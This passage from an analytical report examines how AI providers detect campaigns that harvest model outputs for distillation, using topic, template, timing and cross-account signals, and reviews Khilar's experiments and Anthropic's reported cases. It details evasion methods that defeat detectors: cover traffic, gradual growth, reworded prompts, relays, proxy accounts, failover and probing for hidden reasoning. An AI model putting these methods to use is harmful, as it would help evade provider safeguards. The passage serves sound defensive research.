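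In the same comparison, the test caught 73% of campaigns that used human-written mathematics questions, a higher share than for campaigns that used generated ones. It was evidently detecting the subject rather than any sign of machine-made training data.

Weekly recalibration can also help a harvester who expands a campaign slowly avoid detection, because the campaign's queries become part of what the provider treats as normal. When Khilar increased a campaign gradually over the eight calibration weeks, the detection rate of a group-based test he had designed fell from 95% to 12%.

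### Three specialised customers

A firm that turns hospital notes into billing codes sends narrow queries that are also unusual on a general-purpose service, so it belongs in the last row of the simplified table. A harvester collecting medical answers would be in the same row.

The provider could compare the firm only with other medical traffic. The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some support for this. On its medical pair, the detector raised no false alarms and caught every window with a harvesting share of 10% or more. But the legitimate queries in that test were chatbot questions, like those in the reference. Hospital notes are written differently from chatbot questions, so the detector might well flag the firm under this comparison too.

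A detector can also compare the firm with its own past. The firm would then look normal every week, but so would a harvester who had asked the same kind of question since opening the account. This comparison is more useful for finding stolen access. Anthropic reports that the proxy services harvesters use often rely on credentials stolen from legitimate companies. If someone suddenly started using the billing firm's key to send competition mathematics, the comparison should show the change quickly.

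A provider may have only a handful of customers doing biosecurity work, perhaps too few for Liu, Guo and Dong's method, which needs enough legitimate queries to draw many batches. Compared with general traffic, a biosecurity laboratory would stand out at once, whether or not it was collecting training data.

Subject matter is weak evidence even about customers a provider already has reason to suspect. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities through trusted-user programmes that rely on evidence about the account and the institution. The laboratory could pass such a check, but the check is designed to prevent misuse of biological knowledge, and an approved customer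 could still train a model on the answers.

A mathematics tutoring service is hard to distinguish from someone harvesting model outputs, because both may send the same questions. If mathematics makes up 1.5% of general traffic but all of the service's traffic, the service's share is nearly 70 times the average. Its queries also surge before exams, which on a small platform could shift the overall mix of topics for the week.

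Khilar tested whether the wording of questions could help identify collection campaigns, since students write more messily than people who compile datasets. He took groups of accounts that his monitor had already selected and applied a classifier that separates dataset prompts from ordinary chat. At a 1% false-positive rate it caught no campaigns, because the accounts whose prompts looked most like dataset prompts each week were legitimate. One of them could easily be a tutoring service that sends textbook exercises on its students' behalf.

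For all three customers, the provider learns more by checking whether the subject fits the account. Constant mathematics questions are expected from a tutoring company but odd from an account registered to a florist. A harvester can claim to be a tutoring company, but the provider can check that claim.

### Dangerous capability from harmless subjects

Published measurements support part of Anthropic's claim that a student model can gain dangerous capabilities from harvested exchanges about other subjects. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training on harmless material from a related field raised a model's dangerous capability, while material from more distant fields raised it much less. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, so the result is not fully independent. The weaker effect of distant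 fields also suggests a limit to Anthropic's explanation that general reasoning carries over between domains.

If related fields matter most, a provider could extend its monitoring to them, but it would then watch many more students, teachers and ordinary companies. If general reasoning also carries over, as Anthropic believes, the provider would have to look for harvesters who don't need to concentrate on any subject. The campaigns Anthropic described in 2026 mostly sought coding, tool use and reasoning, which many paying customers also want.

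Topical detection is weakest against collection that covers many topics. At the threshold that caught 60% of Khilar's mathematics campaigns, the discrepancy test caught 32% of the programming campaigns. It caught 1% of campaigns drawn from Alpaca, a broad set of generated instructions, which is the same rate at which it flagged prompts picked at random from real users.

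## Templated prompts

A harvester who collects answers on many subjects may still phrase every request the same way. A templated prompt combines a fixed instruction, such as "Translate this sentence into Welsh and explain each verb", with a slot for text that changes each time, in this case the sentence to translate. A provider can search for repeated instructions without knowing the subject, so it might find broad campaigns that detection by topic misses.

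### Measuring repetition

Some requests are identical, as when a script sends the same test question every minute to check that a service is running. A provider can find these with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and different texts almost never share one. The provider stores one code per request and counts how often each code occurs.

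Changing one character of a request changes its hash completely, so hashing whole requests misses any template with a slot. Hashing only the text before the slot can still work, because that text is the same in every request built on the template. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide for developers, describes a system that hashes the opening of a prompt so that the company can reuse its earlier processing of the same text. A timestamp in the hashed portion stops the hashes from matching, even if the rest of the text is unchanged.

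For fixed text with changing slots, a provider can instead measure how many short word sequences two prompts have in common. Take these two:

- Solve this problem and show each step: what is 12 times 7?
- Solve this problem and show each step: what is 45 minus 9?

Ignoring punctuation and capitals, each prompt has twelve words and therefore ten sequences of three consecutive words. Seven of these, from "solve this problem" to "step what is", occur in both prompts. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in the two together:

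J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 7 / (10 + 10 − 7) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54

This measure misses templates with long slots. If a 20-word instruction comes before two unrelated documents of 1,000 words each, the prompts share only 18 of 2,018 sequences, and J falls below 0.01. The provider could better detect these templates by comparing only the openings of prompts, or by looking for long sequences that recur in many requests.

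Comparing every pair of prompts is also impractical, since the 3 million requests on Alibaba's busiest day form about 4.5 trillion pairs. A shortcut called MinHash applies a hash function to every sequence in a prompt and keeps only the smallest result. The probability that two prompts have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity, J, so a provider can estimate J by repeating this with about a hundred hash functions and calculating the fraction that match.

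Comparing word sequences doesn't help when the wording changes but the task structure stays the same. The prompt "Work through the following question and explain your reasoning: what is 45 minus 9?" shares no three-word sequence with the first prompt above, so J is 0. Embeddings should still place the two close together, and a clustering program can then group nearby prompts. But embeddings combine the form of a request with its subject, so a cluster may contain one harvester's template or many people's arithmetic questions.

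Khilar tried to separate the two by measuring each group of accounts at two scales. A coarse measurement responds to broad topics, while a fine one responds to near-duplicates and templates. His score is

T = log S(coarse) − log S(fine),

where S is how concentrated the group's queries are at that scale, with 1 for unrelated queries. Suppose a group of students paste in the same homework question, and S is 8 at both scales. Their score is 0. A group asking many different mathematics questions might have a coarse S of 8 and a fine S of 2, which gives log 4, or about 1.4.

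Heavy repetition therefore lowers the score. Khilar had expected harvesters to send generated questions with the duplicates removed, whereas near-duplicates were typical of groups of ordinary users. In the weeks he used for development, the score caught 93% of campaigns built from generated mathematics questions, with 0.7% false alarms. But a separate comparison contradicted his explanation, since the score caught human-written questions more often than generated ones (94% versus 79%). Like the discrepancy test, it was apparently responding to the questions' subject, so the experiment doesn't establish that a lack of near-duplicates is a sign of harvesting.

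### Why harvesters use templates

A training set needs a uniform format because the developer's software has to find the reasoning and the final answer in every reply, and the student model will imitate whatever format it sees. The easiest way to get thousands of replies in one format is to attach the same instruction to every request.

The set also needs wide coverage, because repeating the same question adds little after the first few replies. A harvester therefore tends to keep the instruction fixed and fill the template's slots with text that rarely repeats. Anthropic reported in February that some of the campaigns' prompts were used to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on each attempt.

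A harvester could avoid a recognisable template by rewording every request. Khilar tested a version of this by having a language model rewrite school mathematics problems in the style of real chatbot users. Given one rewrite and one real message, a classifier could tell which was which 97% to 98% of the time, and only 7.9% of the rewrites passed as real. After he resampled the rewrites to match real messages as closely as possible, the campaign evaded all his detectors, but it was only as varied as about 151 distinct prompts. The student model gained 4.4 percentage points from it, compared with 10.4 from an undisguised campaign of the same size. The rewriting model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a current frontier model would probably write more convincing messages.

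Other harvesters have no template of their own because they don't write the requests. Anthropic found that Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude, and that DeepSeek forwarded requests from people using coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. These tools add standard instructions to what the user types, so a provider searching the forwarded requests for repeated text would find the same instructions that the tools' ordinary users send.

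### The Alibaba prompt

In the clearest reported case of a harvester's template, Alibaba's pipeline added the same instruction, to write out reasoning between tags, to software engineering, agentic tasks and other long jobs. The replies therefore shared a format but covered many kinds of work. Alibaba saved them, converted them into training examples and, according to Anthropic, used them for three versions of its Qwen models.

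Anthropic doesn't explain in its September report how it connected the campaign's accounts, although Khilar cites the report for the claim that the fixed prompt also linked them. Anthropic mentions the prompt only in describing how Alibaba collected reasoning. In a separate passage on its defences, Anthropic says it finds accounts belonging to proxy networks through metadata and signs of irregular activity, then tries to attribute them to an organisation.

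Khilar's explanation is plausible, since the same unusual instruction in over 3,500 supposedly unrelated accounts would be strong evidence of a link. But investigators could equally have linked the accounts through payment or network data and noticed the prompt afterwards. The case is good evidence that a very large campaign used a template, but not that a search for templates uncovered it.

Khilar also describes a shared template as a kind of coordination that his detectors caught almost every week. The campaigns in his main experiments consisted of dataset questions, real users' prompts and rewrites, with no shared instruction. He lists wording among the features he didn't test. Adding one long instruction to every request would make them more alike at the fine scale, which could lower his score.

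A fixed prompt could be especially useful for separating requests within an account. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and in February Anthropic described a proxy network that mixed harvesting with unrelated customers' requests. Payment data would show only that the requests came through the same account. A distinctive instruction could show which ones came from the same pipeline, and would still be a clue if the harvester kept using it after moving to new accounts.

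### Requests for reasoning and grading

Anthropic said in February that it had built classifiers to detect harvesting in API traffic, including requests for the kind of written-out reasoning that developers use as training data. In September it described classifiers for "adversarial extraction", which it had strengthened when it launched its Fable 5 model. It has not published a detection rate or false-positive rate for either. The company says it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a campaign, so it bases the decision on more than one suspicious prompt.

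Many customers ask a model to explain its answers. A teacher may want worked solutions, and a bank may need to record why it flagged a transaction. These customers can use an explanation written for the reader. Harvesters have also tried to obtain the model's internal reasoning, which Claude now summarises to make copied transcripts less useful for training. Fewer legitimate customers need the full reasoning that the provider withholds, though some researchers who study how models reason do, and a curious user may try to get around the summary once or twice.

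Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique for obtaining Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A search for repeated text would probably have found the larger campaign but missed the test requests, because their wording varied. A classifier that detected the purpose of the requests could have caught both.

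DeepSeek's campaign also included grading tasks, in which Claude scored answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Anthropic says this made Claude function as a reward model, which scores a student model's answers so that training can make high-scoring answers more likely. A score may be only a few tokens long, so a provider that counted output tokens would underestimate how useful these replies were to the harvester. Zhipu and Xiaomi also used Claude to judge answers, according to Anthropic's September account.

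A grading rubric has to stay the same or the scores won't be comparable, so a grading harvester will almost certainly use a template, and so will a legitimate researcher. Using one model to grade text is standard practice, and Anthropic does it in its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, researchers asked Claude the same questions about each anonymised transcript, including how much autonomy the user had given the model and whether it had succeeded. The next edition drew on a sample of a million conversations, and even one question per conversation would require more requests than Zhipu's cleaning operation sent.

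Anthropic has named a classifier for reasoning requests but none for grading requests. It may have chosen not to disclose one, but grading is also harder to classify by content, because a company checking its customer-service bot and a laboratory training a rival model can use the same rubric. To tell them apart, the provider would have to find out how the scores are used.

### Repetition in ordinary use

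Most applications built on a model send a system prompt, fixed instructions that the developer places before each user's message. An insurer's system prompt might explain how to classify a claim, list the permitted categories and specify the reply format. Only the claim changes between requests.

Providers reward this repetition through prompt caching. They store the processed form of a prompt's opening and charge less when a later request begins with the same text. Anthropic recommends caching for "repetitive tasks with consistent instructions". Reading text from the cache costs 10% of the normal input price on most of its models, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2.

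Suppose the insurer's instructions are 3,000 tokens long and it sends 100,000 claims to Opus 5.5. The instructions alone would cost $1,200 at the normal price of $4 per million input tokens, or $60 at the cached price of $0.20, plus a charge for storing them whenever the cached copy expires. The cached price requires an exact match, so an insurer that reworded its instructions for every claim would pay about twenty times as much for them. Anthropic also advises developers to put the fixed material first and the changing material last, as a typical template does.

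Anthropic never shares caches between organisations, so its caching system alone does not show whether several customers use the same prompt. A provider that wants to find one template in many accounts has to compare their prompts in a separate step.

Coding agents repeat even more text than the insurer. Claude Code resends the system prompt and the entire conversation with every request, according to Anthropic's documentation, so most of each request is the same as the previous one. Two consecutive requests like the median call that Zhu and colleagues recorded would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.99, compared with 0.54 for the two arithmetic prompts. A detector that ranked accounts by repetition alone would put developers at the top.

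Anthropic's Economic Index gives a rough idea of how much business use is automated. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses of its API were automated, compared with about 50% of uses on its chat service. The June 2026 edition defines a use as automated when the user hands over a task with little or no further input. In November 2025, automated use still dominated API traffic, and routine office and administrative work had grown to 13% of that traffic.

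The 77% figure is now out of date. Anthropic's March 2026 edition reports that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply" by February, while Claude Code had grown to a large share of that traffic. It also reports that the shares of automated sales outreach and market monitoring at least doubled in three months. None of these editions counts templates, and less automation doesn't necessarily mean less repetition, since a developer who discusses every step with a coding agent still resends the whole conversation each time.

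### What a template asks for

A prompt feature helps identify harvesters to the extent that they show it more often than other customers do. Suppose 90% of harvesters and 75% of business customers use templates. Finding a template then multiplies the odds of harvesting by only 90/75, or 1.2. If 30% of harvesters but only 1% of business customers repeatedly try to obtain a model's hidden reasoning, finding such requests multiplies the odds by 30. These percentages are invented, and no provider has published the real ones, but the evidence on ordinary use makes it very likely that templated prompts are weak evidence of harvesting.

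The same reasoning applies to the parts of a single template. The tags in Alibaba's prompt are weak evidence of bulk collection, since any developer whose software reads the replies may ask for tags. The instruction to write out the reasoning is stronger evidence, especially when it is attached to millions of varied tasks, because few applications need a full record of reasoning for every kind of work. Grading instructions are weaker evidence than attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, because many companies and researchers grade text with a model.

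Exact repetition is more informative when the wording is unusual and appears in accounts with no apparent connection. The provider still has to rule out a common source, such as a popular coding tool, a prompt that people copied from a tutorial, or one company running the same script from several accounts.

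## Coordination across accounts

If the same unusual instruction appears in many accounts, the same people probably run them. A harvester who avoids such giveaways still has to divide the work among accounts, and a provider can look for signs of this. Payment and network records may link the accounts directly. Otherwise, the provider can compare when the accounts send requests, or what they ask about, and infer that they act together. Classmates, colleagues and customers of the same reseller also act together, so the provider has to work out how a harvesting campaign differs from these groups.

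### Linking accounts by metadata

Metadata is everything the provider records about a request apart from its text. In February Anthropic used it to connect the accounts in a DeepSeek campaign of over 150,000 exchanges, the smallest of three campaigns it described. The accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which a program spreads work over several accounts to get more done and keep going if one fails. The company then used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

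A provider can group accounts through a chain of links. If accounts A and B share a card, and B and C use the same device, the provider can put all three in one group even though A and C have nothing in common. But thousands of strangers may use the same university network, and treating it as a link would put all their accounts in one group. A provider therefore has to give little weight to details that many customers share.

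Harvesters try to remove the links that show their accounts are coordinated. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba's first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Moonshot's earlier campaign used several account types and access routes, which Anthropic said made it harder to recognise as one operation.

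Metadata may also point to a business that supplies accounts rather than to a harvester. The mixed proxy network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and linking them all would show only that one business controlled them.

Banning one pool of accounts can help a provider identify another. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second. If the same work resumes elsewhere soon after a ban, the provider has reason to connect the two pools even if they share no registration details.

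### Linking accounts by timing

In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tried to link accounts using only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished. Most collection programs run a fixed number of workers. Each worker sends a request, waits for the full answer, then sends the next request, often through a different account. If eight workers share forty accounts, at most eight accounts are busy at once, and the number stays fairly steady because a worker that finishes on one account soon starts on another. The number of busy accounts among forty unrelated customers varies much more.

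Khilar measures the difference with the ratio

R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i at a given moment, N is the total for the group, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. The variances of independent accounts add up, so R is 1. If the workers are each busy a fraction p of the time and choose among M accounts at random, R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M). With p = 0.8 and M = 40, R is about 0.2.

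On Khilar's test server, R was 0.096 for a simulated campaign, 0.097 for a simulated company that spread one queue of work over ten of its own accounts, and 1.11 for forty simulated people. Timing can show that accounts share a program, but R did not distinguish this company from the campaign.

The method works better when the provider already suspects a few accounts. Khilar started with a fifth of a group's accounts and ranked all the others by how well their timing matched that of the first accounts. For four of the arrangements he tested, a randomly chosen member of the group ranked above a randomly chosen outsider at least 92% of the time after 20 minutes. The figure was at least 94% when he planted simulated groups in three hours of real traffic from the year-long trace that Nixon and colleagues published. One of the four groups was the innocent company, whose accounts the method ranked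 almost perfectly, so if the first suspects are innocent, the method will lead the provider to their colleagues.

The first alarm therefore has to be reliable. Khilar cites an October post in which Anthropic reported a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its distillation classifiers. The company's February and September reports do not include this figure.

When Khilar searched all the accounts without any suspects to start from, he failed to find the planted group in any of the three hours. A harvester who knows about the method can also evade it. In Khilar's simulations, evasion barely slowed the campaign when the provider's rate limits were loose, but reduced its speed by about 40% when the limits were tight and the campaign could run only a few requests at once.

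Khilar's search did find groups that he had not planted. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. If the requests had been assigned at random, the busiest and quietest accounts would typically have differed by about 60 requests, not 8, so a program was almost certainly assigning them to each account in turn. Another hour contained a similar group of 56 accounts. These groups support Nixon and colleagues' suggestion that some customers split their traffic over several accounts. Khilar could not tell who ran the accounts, and notes that sharing accounts in this way may be legitimate on that platform.

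### Comparing what accounts ask

In his earlier study of queries, Khilar assumed that the provider has no metadata linking the accounts. For legitimate traffic, he used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. He developed his methods on about a million English messages from the 56 weeks ending in April 2024. WildChat doesn't identify accounts, so he treated each of its 98,331 hashed IP addresses as an account. A typical test window covered one week and included 64 to 364 accounts, each with at least ten queries. To simulate a campaign, he replaced 50 of these accounts with harvesting accounts.

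The monitor first gives each account a fingerprint that summarises its queries. Imagine that every query is an arrow of the same length, whose direction depends on the query's embedding. Similar queries have arrows that point in similar directions. If an account keeps returning to one subject, its arrows add up to a long one, while the arrows of unrelated queries mostly cancel. The monitor repeats this with 300 random rules for turning embeddings into directions. In symbols, the total arrow for account a under rule j is

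ρₐ(ωⱼ) = Σ exp(−i ωⱼ · φ(x)),

where the sum runs over the account's queries x, φ(x) is the embedding of a query, and ωⱼ is the random vector that defines the rule.

An account could have long arrows just because its subject is popular, so the monitor subtracts what the same number of typical queries from the previous four weeks would produce, then rescales the difference to allow for ordinary variation. The result is a list of numbers, yₐ, that describes how the account differs from recent traffic.

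The monitor next builds the cross-account matrix, which has one row and one column for each account. The entry for accounts a and b is proportional to yₐ · y_b. It is positive if the two accounts differ from recent traffic in the same way and close to zero if their differences are unrelated. Fifty accounts that all send school mathematics therefore form a block of positive entries. To find such a block, the monitor calculates the matrix's leading eigenvector, which gives the largest weights to the accounts in the strongest block. It then selects the smallest group of accounts that carries half the total weight and calculates the group's two-scale score T, described under templated prompts.

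The matrix also includes each account's similarity to itself, and these self-terms can hide a campaign. Suppose a student who asks only about chemistry has a self-term of 100 and entries of 0 with everyone else, while each of 50 harvesting accounts has a self-term of 2 and an entry of 1 with each of the other 49. A group's score is the largest eigenvalue of its block of the matrix, which here equals one member's self-term plus its entries with the other members. The student scores 100 and the campaign scores 2 + 49 = 51, so the monitor selects the student. Setting all self-terms to zero lowers the student's score to 0 and the campaign's to 49, so the monitor selects the campaign instead.

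Khilar calls this step hollowing. He also divides each entry by the sizes of the two accounts' fingerprints, so that the entry depends on whether the accounts differ from recent traffic in the same direction, not on how strongly they differ. Cover traffic, which a harvester sends to disguise its accounts, weakens each account's difference but changes the shared direction much less. In the development weeks, the new matrix raised detection of campaigns with cover traffic from at most 2% to between 46% and 48%.

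### The benign-coordination barrier

The monitor will select a group every week, whether or not there is a campaign, because some group of customers is always the most alike. It raises an alarm only if that group's score is above a threshold based on earlier weeks. Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier. If α is the intended false-positive rate, the barrier B satisfies

P(highest score of any legitimate group in a week ≤ B) = 1 − α.

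The monitor detects a campaign only if the campaign's score is higher than B. With α at 1%, the most distinctive legitimate group scores no higher than B in 99 weeks out of 100. A campaign may therefore be far more coordinated than the average set of customers and still go undetected.

How hard it is for a campaign to avoid detection depends on the service's legitimate customers. In a simulation with 100 users of an image classifier, Khilar's general-purpose detectors caught every campaign until the traffic included a concentrated group of ten legitimate users, and then they caught none. The legitimate groups were roughly three to six times as concentrated as the campaigns.

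A provider has to calibrate on whole past weeks to measure the barrier, because shuffling queries or accounts between weeks to create more "normal" ones would break up the classes and company teams that set the threshold. But comparing real weeks with shuffled ones does show how coordinated customers are. In the development weeks, the strongest block in the hollowed matrix was 1.14 times as strong as in shuffled weeks, so customers acted together only slightly more than chance would produce. In 17 later weeks the ratio was 2.22, so a single early measurement would have been out of date within months.

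If legitimate groups sometimes behave exactly like a campaign, no analysis of queries can get around the barrier. Let π be the probability that such a group appears in a week without harvesting. Suppose its queries follow the same statistical pattern as the campaign's and are independent of everyone else's. A week with the campaign then looks just like a legitimate week in which the group appears, so any test must flag the two equally often:

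P(alarm | campaign) = P(alarm | group appears).

The weeks in which the group appears and the test raises an alarm are only some of the weeks with false alarms. Therefore

π × P(alarm | group appears) ≤ P(alarm in a legitimate week) ≤ α,

and dividing by π gives

P(alarm | campaign) ≤ α / π.

Suppose a university course sends the same kind of questions as a harvester in 100 of 1,000 legitimate weeks, so π is 10%. A false-positive rate of 1% allows ten false alarms. Even if all ten fall in weeks when the course is active, the test flags only 10% of those weeks, so it can catch at most 10% of campaigns. If the course is active every other week, the limit is 2%, and to catch 80% of campaigns the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 40% of legitimate weeks. The limit applies only to tests based on queries, and payment records might still distinguish the course from the harvester.

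If a campaign is similar but not identical to legitimate groups, the provider can collect evidence over time. This takes about ln(1/α) / D weeks, where D is the average evidence from one week of the campaign. With α at 1%, that is 4.6 / D, or about nine weeks if D is 0.5 and 92 weeks if D is 0.05. The formula assumes that the campaign continues unchanged and that the weeks are independent. Independence is doubtful when a service's customers include students on a term-long course.

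### Tests on unseen weeks

Khilar made many of his design choices after seeing results from the same 24 weeks, so his figures for those weeks are probably too favourable. He then fixed the methods and ran them once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. He tested three versions: one kept the self-terms, one used the hollowed matrix, and one scored up to twenty candidate groups in the hollowed matrix and took the highest score. The percentages are shares of weekly tests, with thresholds set in advance.

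| | Self-terms kept | Hollowed | Hollowed, several groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False alarms | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Generated mathematics questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, with cover traffic | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Random prompts from real users | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is the best evidence that a provider can find coordinated harvesting from queries alone. In the development weeks, monitors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of such campaigns. The mathematics questions came from a dataset made for training models, and the comparison with random prompts shows that the monitor works only when the questions differ from what most people ask. The monitor also flagged legitimate evaluation sweeps on similar questions.

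The false-positive rate is less certain than the table suggests. Khilar tested many windows from each week, but windows from the same week share most of their traffic, so the real sample is the 17 weeks. Only two or three of them produced any false alarms. In the development weeks, the hollowed version raised no false alarms in 960 windows, but those windows came from only 24 weeks. A monitor that falsely flagged 12% of weeks would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 24 weeks.

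Cover traffic completely defeated two of the three versions, but the hollowed version caught 96% of campaigns with cover traffic when it examined all of a week's accounts with at least five queries. Gradual growth was more damaging, cutting detection of undisguised campaigns from 98% to 32% for the hollowed version, from 80% to 2% for the version that kept the self-terms, and from 89% to zero for the version that scored several groups.

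An alarm identifies only some of a campaign's accounts. In the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts selected by the version that kept the self-terms were harvesting, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. A provider could use them to find the rest, as in the timing study. When Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and added those most similar to them in the hollowed matrix, he recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. However, he assumed that the provider knew how many accounts the campaign had.

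### Campaigns in large populations

The planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of each window in the main tests. The share would be far smaller at a real provider. For example, the 3,500 accounts Alibaba used would be 2.5% of a service with 140,000 accounts.

Khilar found no detector that combined an acceptable false-positive rate with useful detection when harvesting accounts made up 2.5% or less of the population. In one experiment, he kept the campaign at 50 accounts and about 1,640 queries while adding legitimate accounts. The table shows the results for the version that kept the self-terms.

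| Accounts in the population | Harvesting share | Campaigns detected |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

These results are optimistic because Khilar chose each threshold afterwards to give a false alarm rate of exactly 1%. He also built the populations from accounts active in different weeks, which probably removed many groups of people who acted alike in the same week.

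When Khilar gave the monitor the campaign's 50 accounts, their score was above the threshold at every population size. The monitor failed because it selected other groups first. The version that scored several groups found at least 93% of undisguised campaigns even among 10,000 accounts, but again only with thresholds chosen afterwards. With thresholds set in advance, its false-positive rate was 5% or higher.

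Dividing customers into small windows doesn't solve the problem, because it also divides the campaign. When each window contained only one harvesting account, every detector failed in all 352 tests. Metadata helps more because it can identify the first few accounts, so the provider doesn't have to find them among thousands.

WildChat also differs from the traffic a provider would most want to monitor, because it contains consumer chat, while harvesters mostly use automated access, where templates and shared scripts are more common. Treating addresses as accounts adds errors that can hide coordination or falsely suggest it. A class on one campus network may count as a single account, while one person using a VPN, which changes the visible address, may count as several. It is therefore unclear whether the barrier would be higher or lower at a real provider.

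### The Moonshot relay

The mathematics campaigns were detectable because their questions came from a dataset. A company with its own customers can instead collect answers to their questions. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude, mostly to the larger Opus models, and presented Claude's answers to customers as Kimi's. Most of the 5,380 accounts it used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot declined to comment on the allegation to Bloomberg, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

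Each account carried only about six requests a day. If these look like an ordinary customer's requests, the detection rate cannot exceed α / π. Groups of ordinary customers are present every week, so π is 1, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate can catch the relay at most 1% of the time, even with larger windows and better embeddings.

It is uncertain whether relayed traffic looks the same, and Khilar did not simulate a relay. One person's requests usually have some continuity, as when someone works on the same program for a week. If a relay sends each new request through whichever account is free, one account may carry a Python error, a wedding speech and a tax question from three different people. The relay may also forward only some kinds of request. DeepSeek, for example, selected requests from people using coding tools, so the traffic it relayed was probably narrower than its customers'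 requests as a whole.

The text of the requests may also conflict with the metadata. Anthropic found that one Kimi customer was an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company. The engineer's requests contained code and working credentials from several Chinese firms. These requests would look odd in an account that seemed to belong to someone in Singapore. But many people in Singapore work with Chinese companies, and a provider would have to read customers' requests closely to notice the conflict.

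Whether timing reveals a relay depends on how the relay assigns requests to accounts. Khilar's classifier labeled the two large groups in the production trace as relays that sent requests through their accounts in strict rotation. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the Moonshot relay, but it generally detects proxy accounts through metadata and irregular activity, so it may not have used the queries at all.

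Finding the relay would still not show how much of its traffic was collected as training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. Any exchanges it did not save were unauthorised use of Claude, but not data collection.

### Legitimate groups that act alike

A class with one deadline is the simplest example of innocent coordination. Thirty students may ask about the same chapter on the same evening, from accounts that otherwise have little in common. If they paste in the same question, their near-duplicates lower the two-scale score. If the teacher sets each student different problems, the class sends varied questions on one subject, just as a harvester would. The students probably have older accounts than a harvester, separate payment cards and other interests. Their activity also drops after the deadline,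 so a provider that waits a few weeks before acting will avoid some false alarms. Waiting is less useful for a course that sets mathematics problems every week, because the activity continues.

A company's teams may coordinate much more closely than a class. They may share a template, a subject and a program that spreads work over several accounts, which made the simulated company in the timing study look like a campaign. Usually the company pays for all the accounts openly, so the provider can treat them as one customer. The difficult cases are teams that pay with separate cards, contractors who run a client's script from their own accounts, and resellers. Like a harvester's accounts, theirs share work but have no declared connection.

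A model-routing service lets developers reach many companies' models through one interface. Like the Moonshot relay, it sends many people's requests through its own accounts, so the queries come from real users. A legitimate service tells its customers which model answers them and has the provider's permission to resell access. The provider can check its own records for that permission, but it can't see from the traffic what the service tells its customers or whether it keeps their exchanges with the model.

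A routing service can itself be a way to collect model outputs. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect exchanges for training. It bases this on the hidden ownership and the choice of models, since the people using the service may have been ordinary developers asking ordinary questions. This evidence is circumstantial, and Anthropic doesn't report finding those exchanges in MiniMax's training data.

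## Legitimate work that shows the same patterns

Some ordinary work, such as testing a model, triggers three or four of the signals at once. An evaluation sweep runs a whole test set through a model to measure its performance, so it sends many requests on the same subject in the same format. If several colleagues divide the sweep among their accounts, the accounts also look coordinated.

### A month of benchmark testing

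Suppose a university team wants to measure how much a model knows about dangerous biology. It uses the 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions from a public benchmark, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The questions test knowledge related to biological weapons but leave out the most sensitive details.

In the first week, one member tries 50 questions from a single account to check that the team's program works. In the second week, the team runs the full set. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the team asks each one ten times, which takes 12,730 requests. Ten members send them from their own accounts over five days. In the third week they repeat the whole run with a reworded instruction, because wording can affect a model's score. They spend the fourth week writing up the results. The month's total is

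50 + (1,273 × 10) + (1,273 × 10) = 25,510 requests.

During a run, each account sends about 255 requests a day, close to the rate of Zhipu's cleaning operation. A threshold of 10 requests a day would flag the team, but a threshold of 500 would not. If the members opened their accounts for this project, they would also go straight from no use to heavy use.

The topic signal fires as soon as the full run starts, because few customers ask about dangerous biology. A provider with a limit of 1,000 requests per group on the subject would flag the team on the first day, when the team sends about 2,500. The template signal fires because every request in a run has the same instruction.

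The team's accounts also show the coordination signal. The ten accounts share an instruction, a subject, working hours and probably a university network. When one account reaches its rate limit, the team's program passes the remaining questions to another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, lists a similar practice, automated failover from a blocked route to another, among harvesters' advanced tactics.

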